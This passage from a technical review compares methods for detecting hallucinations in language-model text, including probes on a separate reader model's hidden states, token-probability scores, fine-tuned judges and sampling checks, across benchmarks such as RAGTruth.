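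For a given writer, the largest reader, Qwen3 32B, typically detected hallucinations best. Smaller readers generally lost more accuracy on answers from stronger writers, though they remained usable. The paper shows the cross-model scores only in charts, and its text doesn't give the size of these differences.

Each reader also generally did best on its own model's answers. The paper suggests that patterns specific to each model's answers helped its own detector. The 32B reader therefore generally did better on its own answers than on those of smaller models, whereas Obeso and colleagues found that all their readers did worse on text from larger writers. The 32B reader can do best on its own answers and still be the better choice for other writers. In a made-up example, it scores 0.87 on its own answers and 0.85 on the 8B model's, while the 8B reader scores 0.80 on the 32B model's answers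 and 0.84 on its own. Each reader does best on its own answers, but the 32B reader scores higher on both sets.

Scores for models reading their own answers show why researchers have to keep the writer fixed when they compare reader sizes. In each cell, the left number is the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe, and the right number is the AUROC with trained embeddings.

| Model | Trivia | School mathematics | Medical exam questions |
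|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 / 0.793 | 0.821 / 0.879 | 0.514 / 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 / 0.856 | 0.776 / 0.839 | 0.700 / 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 / 0.868 | 0.704 / 0.783 | 0.737 / 0.838 |

With larger models, detection gets better on medical questions and worse on mathematics. On trivia, the effect of size depends on the detector, so the table shows no consistent effect overall. When a model reads its own text, a larger model is a better-informed reader, but the errors it still makes as a writer may be harder to find. Same-model scores combine these two effects.

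In the trivia column, the ordinary probe scored no higher with the 32B model than with the 0.6B one, although the larger model has surely learned more trivia. Trained embeddings raised the score by 0.113 for the 32B model and by 0.027 for the 0.6B model. One possible explanation is that the larger model's hidden states can reflect more of what it has learned once the input is right. Another is that the detector has more trainable parameters on larger models. With five extra embeddings, it has about 6,000 on Qwen3 0.6B, 25,000 on the 8B model and 31,000 on the 32B model. The detectors therefore had unequal capacity despite equal training data, and the comparison by Obeso and colleagues has the same weakness.

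All the cross-model scores also come from training and testing on the same kind of question. When the researchers trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on mathematics and medicine and tested them on its trivia answers, AUROC was 0.55 with an ordinary probe and 0.63 with trained embeddings. The detectors needed examples of trivia answers to make much use of what Gemma had learned about trivia. The advantage of a large reader might therefore be smaller on text unlike the detector's training examples.

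### Token probabilities instead of probes

A score that needs no training avoids both problems. Yeh and colleagues used such scores on the ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) biographies in which they had labelled 18,785 small units of meaning. Seventeen open models read the text, from phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, with about 141 billion. The scores were computed from the probabilities that each reader assigned to the tokens ChatGPT had written, without a probe on the hidden states.

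The simplest score for token $x_i$ is

$$u_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ means all the tokens before it. The score is high when the reader gave the token a low probability, and a unit's score is the average over its tokens. If the reader gives "2004" a probability of 0.5 after "Anna Reiter was born in", the score is 0.69, using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

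A more elaborate score, Focus, adds a measure of how widely the reader spread its probability over other tokens. It counts only likely keywords, such as names and dates, and corrects for how common each word is. It carries over some of the uncertainty from earlier words, so one suspicious detail raises the scores of details that depend on it.

Six model families had readers of two sizes. The AUROCs for the smaller and larger reader were:

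| Family and sizes | Simple score | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.568, 0.574 | 0.784, 0.779 |
| Aquila2, 7B and 34B | 0.544, 0.541 | 0.780, 0.779 |
| InternLM2, 7B and 20B | 0.586, 0.579 | 0.777, 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 0.557, 0.561 | 0.767, 0.768 |
| Yi, 9B and 34B | 0.541, 0.543 | 0.776, 0.769 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 0.574, 0.576 | 0.744, 0.780 |

The reader's size made almost no difference to AUROC. With the simple score, the larger and smaller readers in each pair differed by at most 0.007. With Focus, only Gemma improved noticeably with size, by 0.036. The paper's text gives Gemma's AUROC gain as 0.12, but its tables show a gain of that size only in the area under the precision-recall curve. Phi-2, the smallest of the 17 readers, had the highest AUROC with the simple score, at 0.619.

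These results count against a general rule that larger readers are better, but larger readers may still know more facts. Token probability is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a fact. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a biography that lists an actress's films. The films could be listed in any order, so a reader that has learned all of them divides its probability among several correct titles. The first title then gets a low probability, and therefore a high hallucination score, even though it's correct.

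Much of Focus's success may come from filtering out ordinary words, which would leave a better-informed reader little room to improve it. The labelled units include words such as "is" and "on", which always count as sound. Suppose a score gave zero to half of the sound units because they were ordinary words, gave none of the invented units zero, and ranked everything else at random. An invented unit would outrank the ordinary words every time and the other sound units half the time, for an AUROC of 0.75. Focus achieved 0.78 with most readers, which isn't much higher.

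The readers also assign similar probabilities. Yeh and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B write biographies, then compared each writer's simple scores on its own text with those of six other models. The correlations ran from 0.83 to 0.98, which they take as evidence that a separate reader is a good substitute for the writer. But close agreement with a writer evidently isn't what makes a good reader, because phi-2 agreed least with each writer and was still the best reader of ChatGPT's text on the simple score.

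An earlier experiment shows that parameter count can be a poor guide to a reader's quality. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used token probabilities from open models to check biographies written by GPT-3. LLaMA 30B did noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities, while OPT-30B, an older model of about the same size, scored close to random. LLaMA had trained on several times as much text, which may be why it was the better reader.

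Gupta and Buscaldi found a case in which a smaller reader did slightly better than the writer. They used the hidden states of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to detect the first token of each hallucination in text by Mistral 7B. Their best classifier on these hidden states reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best classifier on Mistral's own. The test had only 57 such tokens, and two of the five types of classifier did better with Mistral's hidden states.

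### What a fair comparison would need

The larger comparisons in which bigger readers did better all involved trained detectors, and all of them varied something besides the reader.

| Comparison | Training data | Trainable numbers in the detector | Did larger readers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's text | More for larger readers | More for larger readers | Yes, at every step |
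| Han and colleagues, ChatGPT's text | More for larger Llama readers | More for larger Llama readers | No, the 70B reader did worse than the 3B and 8B ones |
| Obeso and colleagues, five writers | Possibly unequal | More for larger readers | Yes |
| *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trivia | Same number of questions | More for larger readers | Typically |
| Yeh and colleagues, ChatGPT's text | None | None | Almost no difference |

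A larger reader probably helps a trained detector find factual errors, since three separate groups found this advantage with different models and kinds of text. But it doesn't always help. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the 70B Llama reader produced a less accurate detector than the 8B one while using about nine times as much computation.

It is even less certain that the benefit of a larger reader comes from its knowledge. Size had little effect when the reader had a source document, which fits that explanation. The best and worst readers differed by only 0.015 among the four tested by Rathmayr and colleagues, and by about 0.023 among the seven tested by Singh and colleagues. This evidence is indirect, though, because those experiments also used different writers, labels and detectors.

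Researchers could control the training data by fitting every reader's probe to the same labelled claims. They should repeat this with training sets of several sizes, because using only a small one could put the larger readers at a disadvantage. They could equalise the probes by compressing every reader's hidden states to the same length, as Rathmayr and colleagues do with 512 numbers.

Neither step would show whether the larger reader did better because it had learned more. To test that, the researchers would have to find out which facts each reader had learned, then sort the test claims by whether both readers, neither reader or only the larger one had learned the relevant facts. If knowledge is the reason, nearly all of the larger reader's advantage should come from the last group.

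That advantage could look small in an overall score, because AUROC averages over all the true claims. If the larger reader has learned an extra 20% of the true claims, and its chance of a correct ranking on these rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while nothing else changes, its overall AUROC rises by $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. This is about the same as the gain from 8B to 405B on GPT-4o-mini's text. A better-trained probe could also gain 0.06 by improving slightly on every claim, and only scores on the separate groups of claims would distinguish the two causes.

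## What changes when the reader is given the source

If a user gives the writer a document and asks for an answer based on it, a detector can include the same document in the reader's input, so the reader can compare the response with it. If the document gives Anna Reiter's birth year as 2004 and the response gives it as 2002, the reader's hidden states can reveal the error even if the reader never learned her birth date, because attention lets the hidden state at "2002" depend on the "2004" earlier in the input.

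The reader still needs some general knowledge of language and politics, for example to connect "took her seat in 2012" in the document with "has been in parliament since 2012" in the response. Even small models have that knowledge, and the reader doesn't need to already know when one minor politician took office.

A reader model's prior training can even make detection harder. If the source document omits Reiter's birth year and the writer correctly adds it, the addition is ungrounded, but the hidden states of a reader that has learned the year may not reveal this.

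Many commercial services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and the writer answers from them.

### The RAGTruth collection

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six models: the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model responded to the same 2,965 inputs, which asked it to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, or summarise a news article.

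Two annotators separately marked every unsupported span in each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time about whole responses and 78.8% of the time about spans, and cases where they differed considerably got a third review. In one example, the source gave weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound, and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. The response gave weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict.

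Unsupported additions were much more common than conflicts, and some of them may be true. If a response said that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source didn't mention it, the annotators marked the statement as a hallucination even if it was true. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because such services usually instruct the writer not to add unsupported facts.

Some of the labels in RAGTruth are wrong. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) had GPT-5 examine 100 mistakes that their detector made on this benchmark. GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses to incorrect labels. Even a perfect detector would therefore lose some points on RAGTruth.

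### Four readers and six writers

In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues published the fullest test of a separate reader on this collection. They trained their probes on 15,090 responses and tested them on 2,700 others from different source documents, 450 from each writer.

AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the reader, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. The largest reader has nearly five times as many parameters as the smallest, but their scores differ by only 0.015. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.013, so the ranking of the readers is uncertain.

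The results vary much more between writers. This table gives the 14B reader's scores:

| Writer | Responses with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |

The two closed writers have the lowest scores, but the evidence that their errors are harder to detect is weak. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained unsupported content. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.81 based on so few such responses has a margin of error of about 0.08, and the scores of three of the four open writers fall within it. Singh and colleagues also report separate scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on RAGTruth, but these can't show whether the closed writers' errors are harder to detect. Their processed data no longer recorded who wrote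 each response, so they used artificial groups of 377 responses in place of the real writers.

The mix of tasks may also explain some of the variation. Niu and colleagues found unsupported content in 95% of Llama 2 13B's restaurant descriptions, 40% of its answers and 31% of its summaries. Their counts cover the whole collection, so the test set will differ somewhat. Based on these counts, a detector that recognised only the task, and ranked restaurant descriptions as the most suspicious, would score about 0.79 on Llama 2 13B's text, 0.72 on GPT-4's and 0.70 on GPT-3.5's. Errors in the 13B model's text may therefore look easier to detect partly because they are so concentrated in one task.

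### Why pooling raises the score

The 14B reader's pooled AUROC of 0.894 is higher than its six-writer average of 0.857 because the writers hallucinate at different rates. Suppose writer A hallucinates in 50 of 100 responses and writer B in 10 of 100, and a detector gives all of A's responses one high score and all of B's one low score. Its AUROC is 0.5 for each writer because all of that writer's responses get the same score. In the pooled set, its AUROC is 0.74 because A wrote 50 of the 60 responses with hallucinations and B wrote 90 of the 140 without.

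Pooling tasks has the same effect. The 14B reader's AUROC is 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks instead of the six writers. Scoring each writer separately still mixes tasks, and vice versa, so each average removes only one of the two advantages. A score computed for one writer on one task could well be lower than both averages.

Response length matters less to the probe's score, which fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length. Longer responses are more likely to contain an error, and ranking responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664.

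### Leaving a writer out of training

All six writers also contributed training text, so the scores above don't show how a probe would do on an unfamiliar writer. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore refitted the probes with one writer left out at a time and compared them with probes trained on the same number of responses from all six. Leaving the writer out raised the average AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the reader. For individual writers, the change ranged from −0.012 to +0.027.

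The probe still had some help in this comparison because every writer worked from the same inputs. Even if it had never trained on GPT-4's text, it could have trained on five other summaries of the article GPT-4 was summarising. When the researchers also removed those inputs from training, the average AUROC fell by 0.003. Changes for individual writers ranged from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013.

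They also checked whether equalising the training sets had hidden a loss in performance. They had dropped some of the other five writers' responses to make room for the extra writer's, and this alone changed performance by only about 0.001. They conclude that an unfamiliar writer lowers performance by at most about 0.02, and may not lower it at all.

That limit applies to writers similar to those in training. The training data still included GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was left out, and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 when the 13B version was left out. Only Mistral 7B had no close relative among the other five. All six writers date from 2023, and text by a writer from another company or a later year might differ from the training text more than these six writers' texts differ from one another.

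### Asking the same reader in words

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use the open models. They gave each of their four readers the same input as before, asked whether any part of the response lacked support in the source, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.728 with Qwen2.5 14B. Even the 14B model's AUROC was 0.166 below that of the probe on its hidden states.

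The researchers used a single prompt for the comparison and didn't adapt it to any of the models. Llama scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability on sound responses than on bad ones. This looks more like a poor match between the prompt and the model than an inability to compare two texts. Rathmayr and colleagues treat all four scores as lower bounds on what better prompts could achieve.

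The probe was also trained on 15,090 labelled responses, which would have taught it the annotators' rules, including the one about true but unsupported statements. The prompted models received no examples. Some of the gap between them must therefore come from the labels, not from using hidden states instead of verdicts.

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with a different prompt, which asked models to reason step by step before judging a response. On RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.48, while a detector trained on features from the same model's hidden states reached 0.88. Here too, only the detector had learned from labelled responses.

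### New datasets and the location of errors

Rathmayr and colleagues also ran their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering, between 0.682 and 0.804 on conversations, and between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no conversations, which may explain the low scores on them. But it does contain summaries, and AUROC still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on HaluEval's, so training on a task evidently doesn't guarantee good results on other examples of that task.

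The high scores on questions call for some caution because wording alone is almost enough to identify the false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. The probes weren't trained on those answers, so they couldn't have learned ChatGPT's style from them. But they could still have benefited from a simpler cue, such as length, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth's questions.

Even a correct score from this probe doesn't tell a user which sentence is wrong, because the probe produces one number for the whole response. LettuceDetect, an earlier detector from two of the same researchers, can mark the unsupported words. It is a smaller text model that its makers trained on RAGTruth to label each token. To score a response, Rathmayr and colleagues take its highest token score, $s_{\text{tokens}}$, and average it with the probe's score:

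$$s = 0.45\,s_{\text{tokens}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}$$

LettuceDetect alone has an AUROC of 0.864. A weighted average of its score and the score from the reader's hidden states reaches 0.924 with the 14B reader and 0.915 with the 3B reader. The researchers chose the weights using the test set, but equal weights do almost as well.

The two detectors seem to catch partly different errors. LettuceDetect does slightly better on restaurant descriptions, at 0.897 against 0.880, perhaps because matching words is most useful when the source is structured data. The probe does much better on summaries, at 0.838 against 0.746. A service could use the combined score to decide whether to withhold a response and LettuceDetect's marks to show where the problem might be, although LettuceDetect may mark nothing in a response that was flagged because of the probe.

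### Measuring reliance on the source

The detector in *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence of a response separately. Its reader is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. For each sentence, the detector calculates how much the reader draws on the source and how much on knowledge stored in the reader's parameters.

To measure reliance on the source, they find the piece of the source $c$ that a given attention head attends to most while processing the response sentence $r$. A separate model turns both pieces of text into lists of numbers, $e(r)$ and $e(c)$, which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The head's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

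$$\mathrm{ECS} = \cos\big(e(r), e(c)\big)$$

The score is high if a head processing the sentence about Reiter's birth attends to the passage about her birth, and low if it attends mostly to a passage about tax policy.

The measure of stored knowledge uses the feed-forward step, the part of each layer that transforms a token's list of numbers without using other tokens. Earlier research suggests that models store many facts there. Tan and colleagues convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after this step, and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The score for a layer is the average over the tokens of the sentence:

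$$\mathrm{PKS} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_t^{\text{before}},\, p_t^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A high score means the step changed the reader's prediction a lot, though possibly for reasons other than recalling a fact.

Each sentence gets one source score per head and one knowledge score per layer, for a total of 476 scores. Tan and colleagues removed the largely redundant scores and trained a classifier on the remaining 341, using Qwen3-0.6B's own answers to questions about company financial reports. In those answers, unsupported sentences tended to have lower source scores and, in the later layers, higher knowledge scores. The system flags a whole response if the classifier flags any sentence in it.

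They then used the classifier unchanged on answers from GPT-4.1 mini:

| Writer | Share of flags that are correct | Share of bad responses flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (the reader itself) | 64% | 90% | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 94% | 0.754 |

The percentages for GPT-4.1 mini mean that the detector caught 78 of 83 bad responses and also flagged 46 sound ones. Its F1 was close to the 0.769 that GPT-5 scored when Tan and colleagues asked it to judge the same responses. Qwen3-0.6B's own verdicts scored only 0.448.

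The equal results for the two writers suggest that this detector loses little when it reads another model's text, but F1 also depends on how common bad responses are, so it isn't ideal for comparing writers. Another weakness is that the labels came from LettuceDetect, and the researchers kept only responses for which at least one of two language models agreed with it. A high score therefore means agreement with other automatic detectors, which may miss the same errors. The published results for GPT-4.1 mini also cover whole responses, so they don't show whether the detector flagged the right sentences.

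The method is also slow. Computing the two kinds of scores took 42 seconds per example on a mid-range data-centre processor. The smallest reader that Rathmayr and colleagues used took 0.06 seconds per response, but on a faster processor.

### Earlier readers and the comparison with the writer itself

Several earlier studies probed a separate model, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they are "not aware of prior work" that does so. CH-Wang and colleagues used two other sizes of Llama 2 to read the 13B model's text in 2023. *InterpDetect* and the studies of factual errors by Obeso and colleagues and by Han and colleagues came out in 2025, a year before the paper by Rathmayr and colleagues.

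The closest predecessor is *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, July 2025), which gave Gemma 2 models a source followed by a continuation from a closed OpenAI model, and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state of the last token. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. These scores probably overstate how well it would do in ordinary use, because the researchers told the OpenAI model to insert a made-up detail into each bad summary. They acknowledge that errors made on request may contain patterns that natural errors lack.

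*LUMINA*, another predecessor, needs no labelled examples. The reader processes the response once with the correct documents and once with random ones, and the method measures how much the reader's next-word predictions change. A small change suggests that the response doesn't depend on the source. The method also measures how much the predictions shift from layer to layer, and combines the two measures. Rathmayr and colleagues list *LUMINA* among the methods that need the writer's own activations, but Yeh, Li and Mallick also tested it with separate readers. They used six readers on RAGTruth text from seven writers, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the model that wrote a response wasn't always the best reader for it. On Llama 3 8B's responses, Llama 2 7B did as well as or better than Llama 3 8B.

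Rathmayr and colleagues didn't run their own probe on a writer's hidden states, so they can't say how much accuracy a separate reader costs. Published scores for other detectors on the same writers allow a rough comparison:

| Detector | Model whose internals it uses | Llama 2 7B's text | Llama 2 13B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LUMINA* | The writer itself | 0.765 | 0.857 |
| Xiong and colleagues | The writer itself | 0.841 | 0.896 |
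| Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.842 | 0.916 |

(Rathmayr and colleagues attribute the 0.857 to tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In *LUMINA* itself, that is the score for Llama 2 13B reading its own responses.)

The separate reader did at least as well as the writers. The writer's hidden states may still add something, since Qwen2.5 14B is newer and larger than either writer, and *LUMINA* didn't learn from labels. But a service that can't get the writer's hidden states doesn't seem to lose much when it has the source.

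### What the contrast suggests about knowledge

On RAGTruth, the reader's size made little difference for either Rathmayr and colleagues or Singh and colleagues, whose 3B Llama slightly outscored their 8B one. Singh and colleagues' detector also used the output of a separate text-checking model, which was the same for every reader and may have narrowed the differences between them.

Larger readers did do better in some tests where they were given the source. O'Neill and colleagues used language models to help write 2,000 short stories, some of which ended in a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut. On these, the 27B Gemma reached an F1 of 0.84, and the 9B one reached 0.70 to 0.75. In Singh and colleagues' tests on medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.952 with a 1.4B reader to 0.990 with a 7B one, which they credit to the larger models' biomedical knowledge. Xiong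 and colleagues report that larger readers generally did better on grounding tasks, while Qwen3-0.6B lagged behind.

These results fit the view that a reader can check a claim only against what it learned in training or has just read. A larger reader helps little when the source states the relevant fact, but it does help when comparing the text with the source also requires reasoning or specialist background. This explanation came after the results, though, and nobody has tested it by measuring what the readers had learned.

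The small drop in performance when a writer is left out doesn't show whether models share signs of fabrication. A conflict between a source and a response is there in the two texts, so any competent reader can find it, whichever model wrote the response. Success across writers is therefore expected here whether or not models share such signs.

Obeso and colleagues attributed their readers' lower scores on text by larger models to facts the readers hadn't learned. On RAGTruth, scores also appear to be lower on text by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, even though the source supplies the facts. If this drop isn't an effect of small numbers or the mix of tasks, stronger models' errors are harder to detect for some other reason, such as subtler wording. That reason could also explain part of the drop that Obeso and colleagues found.

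Comparing scores with and without a source doesn't show how much the source helps. The 14B reader averages about 0.82 on the two GPT writers with a source, while the reader models in Han and colleagues' study scored between 0.63 and 0.71 on GPT-4o-mini's biographies without one. But the first figure is for whole responses labeled by people, and the second is for single claims that an automated procedure checked against Wikipedia. The whole responses also include restaurant descriptions, where the task alone is a strong clue to whether a response contains a hallucination.

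One experiment by Rathmayr and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained probes on the same four readers to recognise wrong answers to general questions, without any source, and then tested them on RAGTruth. These probes scored between 0.642 and 0.723, far below the probes trained on RAGTruth, although three of them had over 400,000 training examples. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, compression and numerical precision. When the researchers removed the compression from the RAGTruth probes, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.21. The remaining gap suggests that the signs of wrong answers and unsupported ones overlap only partly in a reader's hidden states, so builders can't expect a probe trained on one kind of error to work well on the other.

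## Whether probing is the best use of a second model

A service that is willing to run a second model on every answer could fit a probe to that model's hidden states, but it could also fine-tune the model to judge answers in words, use it to compare several answers from the closed model, or connect it to a search engine. Any of these alternatives might catch errors that a probe misses, so the case for probing depends on how much accuracy they add and what they cost to run.

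### A fine-tuned judge against a frozen reader

A judge whose score is its probability of "Yes" needs only one forward pass, as a probe does. A service with labelled responses can also fine-tune the judge to answer correctly.

Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, compared judges and probes on RAGTruth. Their reader was Qwen3-4B, an open model that wrote none of the responses. They fitted three kinds of probe to its hidden states and used LoRA to fine-tune it as a judge. They also tested two judges without any tuning: the original Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. The AUROCs were:

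| Detector | Answers to questions | Summaries | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three probes on frozen Qwen3-4B | 0.869–0.880 | 0.765–0.828 | 0.849–0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B as an untuned judge | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B as a fine-tuned judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as an untuned judge | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

The fine-tuned judge beat the best probe by 0.055 on questions, 0.090 on summaries and 0.081 on descriptions. Badly built probes probably don't explain the gap, because the probe that Rathmayr and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 14B, a much larger reader, also scored well below this judge on summaries and descriptions.

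The probes' weaker results don't seem to come from reading another model's text either. When Qwen3-4B answered questions about supplied passages itself, its best probe still scored below the fine-tuned judge on those answers, 0.784 to 0.870.

It's less clear that the training was equal. Parchiev and colleagues write that their detectors "differ only in the signals they consume", which suggests that the judge and the probes were trained on the same labels, but they don't say so outright. The judge also had an advantage unrelated to answering in words, because LoRA adjusted its layers while the probes' reader stayed frozen.

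In fact, a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" is itself a kind of linear probe. A language model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state $h$ by a list of weights for that token. If those lists are $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$, then in the usual design

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

An untuned judge therefore uses weights that the model learned for predicting text, which may suit the task badly. Fine-tuning changes the layers so that $h$ works better with those weights. A LoRA probe changes the layers in much the same way and also fits new weights. The large gap on RAGTruth may therefore come mostly from adapting the reader, but the table doesn't include a LoRA probe to test this.

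GPT-5.4-mini used no labelled responses and did about as well as the best probe on every task. A service that has no labels and can send its text to OpenAI gains little accuracy from the frozen probe on this kind of text.

### What LoRA adds to a probe

Obeso and colleagues measured how much adapting the reader with LoRA helps a probe detect factual errors. On Llama 3.3 70B's long answers, it raised the probe's AUROC from 0.867 to 0.905. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of sound items, it raised the share of hallucinated items caught from 65% to 72%. For the other four models, AUROC rose by between 0.040 and 0.056.

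The gain was less reliable on text unlike the training data. On mathematics problems, LoRA added only 0.011 for the 70B model, and the share of wrong solutions caught at the same false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%.

These models were reading their own answers. In that setting, LoRA either changes what the model writes or requires a second pass over the finished text. A separate reader makes that pass anyway and never has to write, so LoRA only adds computation for training.

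### Judging facts without a source

A fine-tuned judge has a much smaller advantage when there is no source to compare with. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B check single claims from its own long answers. They trained the judge and the probe on the same claims, labelled using web search. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

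| Method | LongFact answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| True-or-false question after written reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Comparison with 20 more answers | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 76.1% | 78.2% |

The fine-tuned judge beat the probe by only 1.7 points on LongFact and 1.2 on biographies. The judge probably has a small advantage, because it also led by 1.2 to 2.4 points in tests with three other models. With a test set of a few hundred claims, though, either of the first two differences could be due to chance on its own. Adding explanations and related questions to the judge's training data raised its LongFact score to 79.6%.

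Qin and colleagues might have been able to train a better probe. They tried hidden states from the last layer and averages over all layers, but not a middle layer alone, which worked better than the last layer for Rathmayr and colleagues.

The probe also generalized less well to a new subject. After training on LongFact claims, it scored 71.1% on biographies, slightly below the 72.3% from a true-or-false question with no training. The fine-tuned judge scored 74.7%.

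Obeso and colleagues got a different result when they asked the two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for this task improved it only slightly. On short trivia answers, the same models had scored 0.81 to 0.89 without fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that a different prompt or training on written reasoning might have helped.

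The size of the judge's advantage therefore seems to depend on the task. This may be because a few thousand labelled examples can teach a model to compare a response with a source, but not the birth dates of people who don't appear in those examples.

### Comparing several answers from the writer

A service can also send the same question to the closed model several times and have a second model check whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, made this approach well known. The approach assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it guesses.

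Repeated answers can reveal the writer's uncertainty, which a reader can't observe from one finished text. Suppose the writer gives three birth years for Anna Reiter equal probability and prints one of them. The chance that ten more independent answers all repeat that year is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000. If the writer has learned the right year, it will usually repeat it, so the check will accept that year even if no open model ever learned it.

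Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, points out that such checks miss an unsupported claim that a model repeats consistently. If the writer has wrongly learned that Reiter was born in 2002, all eleven answers may give that year.

Results so far don't favour sampling extra answers to check long text. In Qin and colleagues' tests, twenty extra answers did no better than one true-or-false question. Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy nearly matched a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's short answers to trivia questions (0.910 against 0.918) and slightly beat it on mathematics (0.852 against 0.845), but was far less accurate on long answers. These probes used the writer's own hidden states, so the comparison overstates how well a probe on a separate reader would do.

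With ten extra answers, the writer's provider also charges about eleven times as much for each question. Someone who has the finished text but not the original prompt or access to the same model can't use the method properly.

### Two other methods that need only the finished text

Bouke's own detector needs a source but no labelled responses. An open model processes the response once with the source and once without it. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $x_t$ and a source $d$, the score is

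$$\mathrm{gap}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\big[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, d) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

A small gap suggests that the source doesn't support the sentence. Suppose the source gives 2004 as Reiter's birth year, and the reader assigns "2004" a probability of 0.9 with the source and 0.02 without it. The gap between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is 3.8. If the response gives 2002 instead, and the reader assigns that year a probability of 0.01 with the source and 0.02 without it, the gap is −0.7.

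The method can fail when the reader model can answer without the source. For a famous president's birth year, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, a gap of only 0.05 even though the source supports the date. Bouke found the method weakest on short factual questions, which a reader model can often answer without a source.

On single sentences from RAGTruth, this score had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 across six readers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest reader used about 1/47 of the computation of an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge that answered a question about each sentence. Part of that reduction comes from using a smaller model, and the judge was more accurate.

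Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, present a detector that also takes one pass and needs nothing from the writer except its text. Let $v_k$ be the vector that an open model computes for token $k$. From labelled text, they fit a matrix $A_{\text{true}}$ that predicts each vector from the previous one in accurate text, and a matrix $A_{\text{false}}$ that does the same in hallucinated text. Leaving out a step that adds products of the numbers in $v_k$, the score for a new text is

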